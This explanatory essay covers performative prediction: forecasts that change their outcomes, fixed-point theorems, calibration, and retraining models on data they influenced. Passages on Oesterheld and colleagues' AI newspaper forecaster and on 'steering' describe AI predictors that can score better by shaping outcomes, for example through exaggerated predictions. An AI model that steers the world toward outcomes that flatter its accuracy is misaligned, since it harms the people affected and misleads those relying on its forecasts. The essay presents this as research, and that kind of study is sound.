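# Performative prediction: how forecasts change the outcomes they predict, and what the forecast horizon does to that influence

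## How a forecast can change what it predicts

Performative prediction is the study of forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. A forecast becomes one of the causes of an outcome when the outcome depends on what people do and they see the forecast before they act. Most forecasts have no such effect. Publishing the date of an eclipse, for example, does not change the moon's path.

A forecast can make the outcome it predicts more likely or less likely. Suppose a respected analyst announces that a certain bank will probably fail within the month. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so when people who believe the analyst hurry to withdraw their savings, the cash runs out and the bank closes. Now suppose a navigation app forecasts that a side road will be clear at half past five. Drivers who would have stayed on the highway turn off, and by half past five the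 side road is full. In both cases, the forecaster may have read the evidence correctly.

A *performative forecast* is one that affects the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the machine-learning work on the subject, describes this effect with a *response function*, which gives the outcome, or its probability, for each forecast that someone might publish. If p is the published probability of an event, f(p) is the probability of the event once p is public. The *response slope* is how much f(p) changes for a small change in p.

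Suppose the bank's chance of failing is f(p) = 0.05 + 0.6p, where p is the probability of failure the analyst publishes. If the analyst publishes 10%, the chance of failure is 11%; if the analyst publishes 50%, it is 35%. The slope is 0.6, and a positive slope means the forecast is *self-fulfilling*, because it makes what it predicts more likely. For the side road, suppose f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the published probability of a jam. A forecast of 10% leads to a jam 74% of the time, while a forecast of 90% deters enough drivers to reduce that to 26%. This slope is negative, so the forecast is *self-defeating* and makes what it predicts less likely. A slope of zero means the forecast has no influence. Real response functions are surely not straight lines, so the slope can differ from one published probability to the next. For example, depositors might ignore a published 2% chance of failure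 but rush to withdraw their money when the figure rises from 20% to 40%.

The two cases also differ in their *forecast horizon*, the time between issuing a forecast and the outcome it predicts. The horizon is perhaps half an hour for the side road, a month for the bank, and years or decades for a forecast about the economy or the climate. A longer horizon gives people more time to hear a forecast and act on it, so its influence may grow with the horizon, but the effect also has more time to wear off.

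### Morgenstern, Merton and the false belief

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought the problem was fatal to economic forecasts. His 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") has a chapter on the effect and use of forecasts. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner restate the argument, any economic forecast with enough authority and reach will cause economic activity that alters the outcome it predicts, which makes the forecast invalid. Morgenstern held that this separates forecasts of social events from forecasts of natural ones. He also thought the economy was too complex to show the regular patterns that forecasters were looking for, according to *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019), a blog post on his time at Harvard.

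The feedback argument proves less than Morgenstern wanted, because a forecast can influence an outcome and still be correct, as the analyst's warning about the bank was. A forecaster can also try to allow for the public's reaction. The public will then react to the corrected forecast, which may require another correction, but this process can end at a *fixed point*, a forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it.

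Twenty years after Morgenstern, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the phenomenon its popular name and its standard example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that the flourishing Last National Bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens more depositors, and the sound bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially "false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He mentioned the opposite type, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

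It mattered to Merton that the prophecy was false at first, because his real subject was racial prejudice. White trade unionists of his day kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that these workers were strikebreakers. Excluded workers who needed jobs took the ones that struck employers offered, and the unionists then cited the strikebreaking as proof. To show that the exclusion came first, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers. He was troubled that the original error is hard to see afterward, because the prophet can cite the actual course of events and appear to have been right all along.

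False rumours seem to bring down sound banks only rarely. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used large language models to search historical newspapers and compiled 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Strong banks did suffer runs, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but runs typically ended in failure only where the bank's finances were already poor. Strong banks survived by demonstrating their strength, getting help from other banks or suspending withdrawals for a while. In *Bank Failures*, a review of the wider evidence, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) add that creditors usually recovered little from failed banks that had suffered runs, which suggests that most of these banks were insolvent anyway. Even the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, fits this pattern. Studies reviewed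 by Biggs (2011) in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* found that the banks that failed had differed from the survivors beforehand.

A modern case shows how hard the causes are to separate. On June 26, 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter to the regulators of IndyMac, a $32 billion savings bank in California. He warned that the bank "could face a failure if prescriptive measures are not taken quickly", as quoted in Time's *IndyMac*. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and the Office of Thrift Supervision closed the bank on July 11. In its press release, *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008), the regulator named the run as the immediate cause and complained that the letter had denied IndyMac the time it needed to recover. Schumer's warning had two audiences with opposite responses. If the regulators had acted on it and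 saved the bank, the warning would have been self-defeating, but the depositors acted first.

A banking consultant said in a Michigan Public (2008) interview that the withdrawals came to about 7% of deposits and that the run had probably only brought forward an almost certain closure. That seems the likelier reading. IndyMac's shares had fallen below $1 on the day of the letter, from a high of $50 in 2006. The regulator also had its own conduct to defend, since the Los Angeles Times, in *Regulators ignored ills at IndyMac*, reported an official finding that it should have stepped in more than two years earlier. If the consultant was right, the letter's influence shrinks as the forecast horizon lengthens. The letter greatly raised the chance that IndyMac would close by mid-July but had little effect on the chance that it would close within, say, two years.

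Cases like IndyMac do not fit Merton's definition well, because the warning was hardly false to begin with. Biggs adds that sometimes there is no prior fact for the belief to be false about. If police charge an unruly crowd because they think it is violent, and the crowd fights back, there may be no answer to whether it was peaceful before the charge. Biggs therefore asks what would have happened under a different belief. If the police would have held back and the crowd would have gone home, the belief was self-fulfilling, whatever the crowd was like before.

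Later writers have mostly done the same. The philosophers King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, don't require the prediction to be false. They don't require it to be published either, since a prediction can affect its outcome from inside a single office or computer. Biggs keeps one condition that they drop, which is that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is happening and think the belief merely reflects the facts. Machine-learning researchers require none of these conditions. Their term *performative* covers true and false predictions and both signs of the slope, even when everyone understands the mechanism, as many drivers presumably do. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, use the term for any predictive system whose predictions steer the world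 towards some outcomes and away from others.

### From publication to score

Someone publishes a performative forecast, others believe it and act on it, and their actions change the outcome. Someone then scores the forecast against that outcome. This chain of events can break at several points.

A forecast can affect the outcome only if someone or something uses it. If an analyst locks the bank forecast in a drawer, it has no effect on the depositors. The user doesn't have to be a person. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video. The platform then displays that video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, even though no person has read the prediction. For this reason, King and Mertens use "employing" a prediction to mean relying on it in any way at all, and they hold that a prediction that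 nobody and nothing employs is inert.

People must also trust a forecast for it to change the outcome, and that trust depends only loosely on accuracy. King and Mertens list some reasons people rely on a prediction, including the forecaster's reputation, wishful thinking, seeing others rely on it, and having no other prediction. A poor forecaster with a strong reputation can therefore face a steep response slope, while an excellent but unknown forecaster faces none. The trust doesn't have to be complete. Biggs points out that a depositor who withdraws needlessly loses little, while one who waits may lose everything. Someone who thinks a rumour of a bank's failure has a one-in-ten chance of being true may therefore sensibly withdraw.

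A forecast can change its outcome only if people are also able to act on it and have a reason to. Merton's contrasting example was Halley's comet, because predicting its return cannot influence its orbit. In traffic, the size of the effect depends on how many drivers are able and willing to respond. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) model a road network in which one fraction of drivers follow an app's recommendations and the rest keep to fixed routes. If that fraction were zero, the app's forecasts would not affect traffic. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) describes how Leonia, New Jersey, closed many of its streets to through traffic at commuting hours and fined outsiders heavily, so that a forecast of empty streets could no longer draw commuters onto them. Residents elsewhere had reported fake accidents to the apps so that a forecast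 of delay would keep drivers away.

Merton's remedy for bank runs was deposit insurance, which leaves depositors free to withdraw their money but removes most of their reason to do so. He noted that American bank suspensions averaged 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929 and 28 a year in the twelve years after federal deposit insurance began. The comparison overstates the effect of insurance, because other banking laws changed at the same time. Biggs cites an estimate that state schemes in the 1920s halved the suspensions caused by runs, but runs caused only a small share of all suspensions.

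A forecast can also affect the last step, from outcome to score, by changing how the outcome is measured. King and Mertens distinguish this from an effect on the outcome itself. Suppose a computer system predicts that a district will have a high crime rate and the police send extra patrols there. The patrols may record more offences even if residents behave as before, and the prediction then looks accurate. Biggs would not count a pure error of perception as self-fulfilment, but the difference hardly matters to a forecaster graded on the recorded figure.

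The usual way to grade a probability is with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which honest reporting scores best, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Performative forecasts violate this condition by definition. The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

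### Accurate forecasts and interfering forecasters

A good score alone is not enough to tell whether a forecast was performative. A teacher who correctly predicts that a pupil will do well may have spotted talent, or may have caused the success by giving the pupil harder work and more encouragement. Biggs's question here is whether the pupil would have done worse if the teacher had expected less. If not, the forecast was accurate but had no effect on the result, so the response slope is zero.

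The cleanest way to test whether forecasts change outcomes is to assign them at random. In a 1960s experiment that King and Mertens describe, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told the teachers at one school that a test had identified children who were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. In fact, they had chosen these children at random, about a fifth of the pupils. Eight months later, those children had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates. Because the selection was random, talent could not explain the difference. The effect is real but modest. Biggs reports a pooled estimate of about a third of a standard deviation from later experiments under favourable conditions.

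A response function records only differences in the outcome, so its slope misses cases where a prediction causes something that would have happened anyway. Suppose the teacher's encouragement made the pupil succeed, but without it the pupil would have found some other motive and still succeeded. King and Mertens call the prediction self-fulfilling even then, because a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have lit the same trees.

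A forecaster may also change the outcome by some means other than the forecast. For example, a man who owns a third of a bank's deposits might write "90% chance of failure by Friday" on a card, seal it in an envelope, and withdraw all his money on Thursday. The bank fails and his forecast scores well, but no other depositor saw the card. We can separate the two kinds of influence by holding the forecaster's other conduct fixed and varying only the number on the card. If the outcome doesn't change, the response function is flat. The distinction is less clear if he withdrew because of what he had written. King and Mertens allow the predictor and the employer of a prediction to be the same person, so they could count the forecast as self-fulfilling if he relied on it. The distinction matters for prevention because keeping the forecast secret stops other depositors from reacting to it, but doesn't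 stop the forecaster from withdrawing his own money.

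## When a published forecast can still be correct

Grunberg, Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret, from public ones. A private prediction comes true if the forecaster understands the situation well enough. They asked when a public prediction can also come true, using the price of a commodity as their example. Simon asked the same question about elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*.

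Solving for the fixed point gives 12.5% for the bank (p = 0.05 + 0.6p) and 50% for the side road (p = 0.8 − 0.6p). No other forecast would be correct in either case.

### Why continuity is enough

The 1954 result also applies to response functions that aren't straight lines. A correct public forecast always exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds, as a probability always does, and the response function is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes very slightly.

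Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who call this the GMS theorem after its three authors, explain it with a pencil and a square. The published probability p runs along the bottom of the square, and the resulting probability f(p) runs up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of f runs from the left edge to the right edge. A pencil that traces it without leaving the paper or the square must touch the diagonal, and the forecast is correct wherever it does.

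To put the same argument in symbols, let the gap be g(p) = f(p) − p. Then g(0) = f(0), which cannot be negative, and g(1) = f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five parties.

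In Simon's bandwagon effect, voters move towards the candidate whom the forecast puts ahead, and in his underdog effect they move towards the one behind. Suppose a pollster knows that a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that a very strong underdog effect lowers her share by 1.5 points for each point by which a published forecast puts her above 50%. If the pollster publishes 52%, her share falls by 3 points to 49% and she loses. If the pollster publishes 50.8%, her share falls by 1.2 points to 50.8%, so she wins and the forecast is correct. With a bandwagon effect that instead adds 0.2 points for each point above 50%, the correct public forecast is 52.5%.

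There is some evidence for bandwagon effects. *Voters Often Opt for Candidate They Expect to Win* (Gill, 2020) describes research on thousands of French elections in which the leader of the preliminary round gained votes, apparently because some people like to vote for the winner. A first-round result is much more trustworthy than a poll, though, so forecasts may well have a weaker effect.

Some critics thought Simon had proved less than he claimed. According to *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (*Inquiry*, 1982), the burden of his proof is "protosociological", not mathematical. This objection has some merit, because mathematics can show that continuous response functions have fixed points but not that people respond continuously. The cosmologist John Barrow objected more specifically, in a 1998 letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement, that Brouwer's theorem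 does not apply to discrete systems like choices, and a voter does choose one candidate or another.

For a large electorate, I think the objection matters little in practice.

If a million voters each change their minds at a different published figure, the result moves in steps of one vote, and some forecast will be right to within a vote. The objection that a correct forecast may not exist is much stronger when many people switch at the same figure, or when a single decision-maker determines the outcome.

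### What the forecaster has to know

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, which the public forecast influences. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the resulting price depends on how much suppliers believe the forecast, so the forecaster has to know that as well as the whole model of the market. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera thinks this is too optimistic, because forecasters might never find the correct public forecast even if it exists.

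Forecast errors can also have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes how Rothschild extended the idea in 1964 to a farm commodity whose price swings. Under certain stability conditions, a perfect public forecast makes the swings shrink until the price settles, but the price never settles if the forecast is imperfect and suppliers believe it even partly.

In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each mistake, which sometimes makes the forecaster's task easier. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a group has enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and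 fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, so the forecaster's main problem is being believed.

### When no forecast is correct

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which no published forecast can be correct. Officials impose social distancing exactly when the published probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds 50%. The example assumes that distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise be certain. If the forecast is 90%, the officials act and the outbreak has no chance of happening. If it is 30%, or exactly 50%, they do nothing and the outbreak is certain. The response function is 1 for forecasts up to 50% and 0 for higher ones, so it never meets the diagonal, where the outbreak's actual probability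 equals the forecast.

No single probability is correct here, even for a forecaster who knows everything about the virus and the officials. Boeken and colleagues instead propose a conditional forecast, which gives one probability of an outbreak with distancing and another without it.

The problem can arise even when distancing is imperfect. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is 90% without distancing and 20% with it. If officials impose distancing only when the forecast is above 50%, no forecast is correct, because a forecast of 50% or less leaves the risk at 90%, and a higher one lowers it to 20%. But if they act on any forecast above 15%, a forecast of 20% is correct, because they impose distancing and a 20% risk remains. A correct forecast is impossible only when the officials' threshold lies between the two risks. Sensible officials would often set it there, because they want to act when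 the danger is serious and stop worrying once they have dealt with it.

If the officials responded less abruptly, a correct forecast would exist again, though it might not be very useful. In the version where distancing works perfectly, suppose the chance that the officials act rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 45% to certainty at 55%. The response function is then continuous, and a forecast of 50% is correct. But the response slope at that point is −10, so a forecast of 51% leads to only a 40% chance of an outbreak. A forecaster would need to know the officials' habits extremely well to find the correct forecast.

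A correct forecast can fail to exist only when forecasts are self-defeating. The response function can avoid touching the diagonal only by jumping from above it to below it. If a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, the function has no downward jumps, so at least one forecast is correct, even if the function has upward jumps.

Abrupt responses are common wherever people use cutoffs. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold. Markets can also lack a correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster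 uses only a very narrow class of data.

The officials in the epidemic example also need time to read the forecast, impose distancing and slow the infections. Boeken and colleagues mention that Bracher and colleagues (2021) kept their Covid-19 forecasts to short horizons because they expected new public health measures to have little effect in that time. A forecast for next week can therefore be correct even when no forecast for the next three months can be.

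### When several forecasts are correct

Self-fulfilling forecasts have the opposite problem, because more than one of them can be correct. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

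f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so f(p) = p at those three values. If the newspaper publishes a 10% chance of a run, the actual chance is 10%, and the same holds for 60% and 90%.

The slope of the response is 0.4 at the 10% fixed point, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. Where the slope is below 1, small deviations from the fixed point shrink, so a forecast of 11% leads to a chance of about 10.4%. At 60% the slope is above 1 and deviations grow, so a forecast of 61% leads to a chance of about 61.2%.

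Suppose the forecaster starts with 55%, works out the chance of a run if that forecast were published, takes the result as the new forecast, and repeats. The forecast falls to 53.8%, then 52.3%, then 50.5%. It reaches about 12% after 13 revisions and continues towards 10%. If the forecaster starts at 65%, the forecast climbs to 90%. Only a forecaster who starts at exactly 60% stays there. Two forecasters who use the same response function and the same method can therefore end up with opposite forecasts, and either would be correct if published.

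Here the forecaster's choice selects the outcome. The depositors would much prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance, but accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can't rely on a forecast that is far from the probability it produces. They recognise that this standard is incomplete. Ideally, they would want a very capable AI forecaster to ignore its influence on the world, or failing that, to choose good fixed points over bad ones. They also suggest using such a system only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable.

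There is exactly one correct forecast, or fixed point, if the response function is continuous and its slope always stays between −c and c for some constant c below 1. The straight-line bank example meets this condition because its slope is 0.6. If the slope rises above 1 at a longer horizon, a forecast that had one correct value could then have several.

### Forecasts that pass every test on a list

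Perdomo shows that a forecaster who makes many predictions can do well even when no single forecast is correct. For example, a health service might predict heart disease from patients' ages and smoking histories, and its predictions might affect their treatment. An inspector receives a list of the patients' details, predicted probabilities and outcomes. The outcomes are either real or faked by tossing a coin for each patient, weighted to match the predicted probability. The inspector may use any test from a list agreed in advance. If the inspector can't distinguish the real outcomes from the fake ones with any of these tests, the predictions are *computationally indistinguishable* from the truth. They may still fail a test that isn't on the list.

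For outcomes that either happen or don't, this is equivalent to a demanding form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Perdomo's condition is that

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

for every test c on the list. Here x is what the forecaster knows about the patient, p is the prediction, y is 1 if the patient falls ill and 0 if not, E is the average over patients, and ε is a small tolerance. If the only test is c = 1 for everyone, the average prediction just has to match the average outcome. A test that equals 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else checks the match among smokers.

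Perdomo shows that such predictions always exist by using existing solutions to a harder problem. In that problem, a forecaster plays repeated rounds against an opponent, who sees the forecaster's rule for making predictions and then chooses the patient and the outcome to make the rule's errors large. Several algorithms drive the average error on every test towards zero, whatever the opponent does. The same algorithms work for performative forecasts, because a public that reacts to forecasts can't be harder to handle than this opponent. The forecaster doesn't need to know the response function, which can have any number of jumps.

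The forecaster runs the algorithm for n rounds on real outcomes and then makes each later prediction with a rule picked at random from those n rounds. With the algorithms Perdomo considers, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the error. No faster rate is possible, even when predictions don't influence outcomes, and the computing time is manageable.

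One of these algorithms, K29, shows why jumps in the public's response don't matter. For each probability it might announce, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar patients and similar predictions. A positive total means those predictions were too low, and a negative total means they were too high. The algorithm looks for a probability at which the total is zero, and if there isn't one, it predicts 0 or 1. The intermediate value theorem applies again because the total varies continuously with the probability, but this time only the forecaster's own formula has to be continuous.

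The random choice of rules is essential. In the epidemic example, a forecaster could choose at random between 50% and 50.1%. Officials would do nothing after a forecast of 50%, and an outbreak would follow, but they would act after 50.1% and prevent it. Outbreaks would then happen half the time, which would almost exactly match the average forecast, and a test that treats 50% and 50.1% nearly alike would detect no error. Yet anyone who knew the officials' rule could see that every forecast was badly wrong. Perdomo's guarantees for K29 cover only tests that vary continuously with the forecast, which excludes a test that separates the two numbers sharply.

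Long horizons make the method much slower, because each round uses the outcomes of earlier rounds. With a ten-year horizon, 100 rounds would take a thousand years.

Even when the method works, the result may be undesirable. Perdomo gives an example in which the chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. No single forecast is correct, but a random mix of 50% and a slightly higher number passes every continuous test. The event then happens about half the time, and the average squared error is about 0.25, roughly the worst possible in this example. If a forecaster always announced 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time, so the forecast would be slightly wrong, but the average squared error would be only 0.01.

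Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. The example also shows that a low error is a poor guide to which outcome to steer toward. A forecaster who always announced 100% would have an error of 0.01 too, and the event would happen 99% of the time. If the event is a heart attack, the two forecasts have the same error but very different outcomes for patients. Perdomo accepts that part of the answer is to choose a measure of success that reflects the broader goals of prediction.

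### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) warned that medical prediction models can be accurate and still harm patients when doctors act on them. Boeken and colleagues cite this paper for the general point that a correct forecast can be harmful.

Suppose 20% of a group of patients survive without an operation and 60% survive with one, and surgeons operate only when the predicted chance of survival is at least 40%. If a model predicts 20%, the surgeons don't operate, and 20% of the patients survive. If it predicts 60%, they operate, and 60% survive. Both predictions are fixed points, but 40 more patients in every hundred die when the model predicts 20%.

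A hospital that used the lower prediction would find nothing wrong if it compared predictions with outcomes. Retraining the model on the hospital's new records wouldn't help, because those records would again show 20% survival. Surgeons could discover the mistake only by operating on some of the patients who the model predicts will die, ideally in a randomised trial.

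## What happens when a model learns from outcomes it has influenced

Organisations usually retrain predictive models periodically on new data, because people and conditions change. If a model caused some of that change, its new training data partly reflect its own earlier predictions, as in the hospital where recorded survival kept matching the predicted 20%.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the machine-learning work on this subject with *Performative Prediction*, in which they worked out where repeated retraining leads.

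### The data a model produces

Machine-learning theory normally assumes that the source of the data stays the same whatever model a developer trains on it. Perdomo and colleagues replaced this fixed source with a *distribution map*, which assigns a data distribution to each setting of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. For a model with parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying it.

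The distribution map covers more than a response function does, because a model may make a separate prediction for each of a million people, and both their outcomes and the information about them can change. In one of the paper's examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to applicants who seem likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Applicants may also change details the bank looks at, such as how many credit lines they have open, without changing how likely they are to repay.

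Under this map, deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. Later researchers have also studied populations that respond gradually.

The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it produces, where the loss measures how bad a prediction was, for example by its squared error. In symbols,

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where z is one person's data and ℓ is the loss. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model.

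A stable model resembles the fixed points described in 1954, but it isn't necessarily correct. For example, a developer who considers only straight-line models can end up with the best straight line through a curved pattern. Retraining won't change that line, even though many of its predictions are wrong.

The strength of a model's influence is its *sensitivity*, ε. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

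W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two models' parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the data points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If ε is zero, the model doesn't affect the data.

### Repeated retraining

Suppose a supermarket uses a single number, θ, to predict how many jars of a sauce it will sell each week. The shop gives the sauce more shelf space when the prediction is higher, which increases sales, so they average 10 + εθ. Under squared-error loss, the best fit to any batch of data is its average, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + εθ.

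With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of 0, retraining gives predictions of 10, then 15, then 17.5, and later predictions approach 20. When the model predicts 20, the shop sells 20 jars on average, so retraining no longer changes the model.

For a self-defeating case, suppose a police force predicts θ burglaries and sends patrols in proportion, so that burglaries average 10 − 0.5θ. Starting from 0 again, the next predictions are 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25. They alternate above and below 6.67, getting closer each time.

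If ε is 1.2 in the supermarket example, successive predictions are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7 jars, and they keep growing. The only stable prediction is −50 jars, and retraining moves the predictions away from it. A real shop would eventually run out of shelf space or customers, so a straight line would no longer describe sales well.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this pattern. Their theorem has two conditions on the loss:

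- The loss is *γ-strongly convex* in the parameters. On fixed data, its graph is shaped like a bowl, and its slope changes by at least γ for each unit that the parameters move.
- The loss is *β-smooth*. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope changes by at most β, and the same limit applies when the parameters move by one unit.

If ε is below γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. The slope of squared error is 2(θ − y), where y is the outcome, so γ and β are both 2 and the threshold is 1. The sensitivity ε measures the size of the effect but not its sign, so it is 0.5 for both the first shop and the police force.

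The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that retraining would produce from their data. On φ's data, the loss is at its minimum at G(φ), so its slope there is zero. Now replace φ's data with θ's. The data move by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the slope at G(φ) becomes at most βε‖θ − φ‖. But the minimum on θ's data is at G(θ), and strong convexity implies that the slope at G(φ) is at least γ times the distance between G(φ) and G(θ). Together, these two facts give

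‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining shrinks the distance between any two models to at most εβ/γ times what it was. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that exactly one stable model exists and that repeated retraining converges to it.

This theorem requires a weak response, which is a stricter condition than the continuous response the 1954 theorem required, but it provides a method that works even if the developer doesn't know how people respond. The method partly addresses Palacio-Vera's doubt that forecasters would ever find the correct forecast.

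The method can still be slow. If εβ/γ is 0.5, seven retrainings remove 99% of the initial distance to the stable model, but if it is 0.9, the same reduction takes 44 retrainings. With a forecast horizon of five years, 44 retrainings would take 220 years, because each one needs the outcomes of the previous model's forecasts.

Dropping any of the theorem's conditions can prevent convergence. One of the paper's counterexamples uses a loss whose graph is a straight line instead of a bowl. The best fit is always at one end of the allowed range, and a tiny change in the data can switch it to the other end. Retraining therefore alternates between the two ends, however weak the influence is. Abrupt responses to forecasts can also prevent convergence. In the epidemic example of Boeken and colleagues, retraining would alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100%, because each forecast causes the opposite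 outcome.

In practice, developers have only a sample of the data, and they often adjust a model slightly instead of refitting it completely. The model can still get close to a stable one in both cases if its influence on outcomes is weak enough. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a choice between deploying every small update and collecting more data before each deployment. Frequent deployment works well when the influence is weak, but waiting leads to faster convergence when it is strong.

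Generative models can also learn from their own output, as when a language model's text ends up on the web and in later training data. One reported result is that such retraining converges if generated data make up a small enough part of the training set.

### Learning and steering

A model can have a low performative risk either because it fits the existing data well or because its deployment makes the data easier to fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two with an identity. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a proposed replacement, then

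PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's average loss on the data that the old model produces. Reducing this loss is *learning* in the ordinary machine-learning sense. The term in brackets is how much the loss changes when the new model's deployment changes the data, and reducing that term is called *steering*.

In the supermarket example, steering sales would not make the forecast more accurate, because the prediction changes average sales but not the week-to-week variation around that average. The stable prediction is therefore also the optimal one.

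Outcomes that either happen or don't are different, because their variation depends on their probability. An event is hardest to predict when it has a 50% chance and easy to predict when it has a 95% chance. Perdomo and colleagues show the consequence with a biased coin, and the same formulas apply to a video platform. Suppose that, without promotion, fans of a genre finish a certain video 60% of the time and other visitors 40% of the time. The model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ for fans and 0.5 − θ for the others. The platform promotes the video to visitors with high predictions and hides it from those with low ones, so the true probabilities become 0.6 + 0.25θ and 0.4 − 0.25θ.

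The stable model has θ = 0.133. It predicts that 63.3% of fans will finish the video, and 63.3% do. The optimal model has θ = 0.2 and predicts 70% for fans, although only 65% finish. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.2300 compared with 0.2322.

The identity explains how an exaggerated prediction can score better. The exaggerating model is worse at learning, because its error on the data that the stable model produces would be 0.2367, about 0.0044 higher than the stable model's. But deploying it makes both groups more predictable, which lowers its error by 0.0067.

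In general, if μ is the groups' initial distance from 50% (0.1 here), the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Minimising performative risk therefore biases predictions whenever they influence the outcome. Self-fulfilling predictions end up too far from 50%. With a self-defeating effect of the same size (ε = −0.25), they end up too close to it, and the optimal model predicts 56.7% for fans when 58.3% finish. The same problem arises when someone scores a single published probability.

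Repeated retraining would not find the exaggerating model. Each retraining fits the latest data without accounting for how the deployed model influenced it, and the stable model has the lowest error on the data its own deployment produces. A developer would find the better-scoring model only by comparing the results of different deployments or by working out how visitors respond.

If a model's influence is weak, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

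### When the stable model is the worst one

This limit can be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the worst model available.

A music service can illustrate their abstract example. The service chooses a number θ between −1 (promoting only folk) and 1 (promoting only jazz). Listeners' taste, z, moves towards whatever the service promotes, so z = 0.8θ. The service earns θz for matching its listeners' taste and pays θ²/2 for the promotion.

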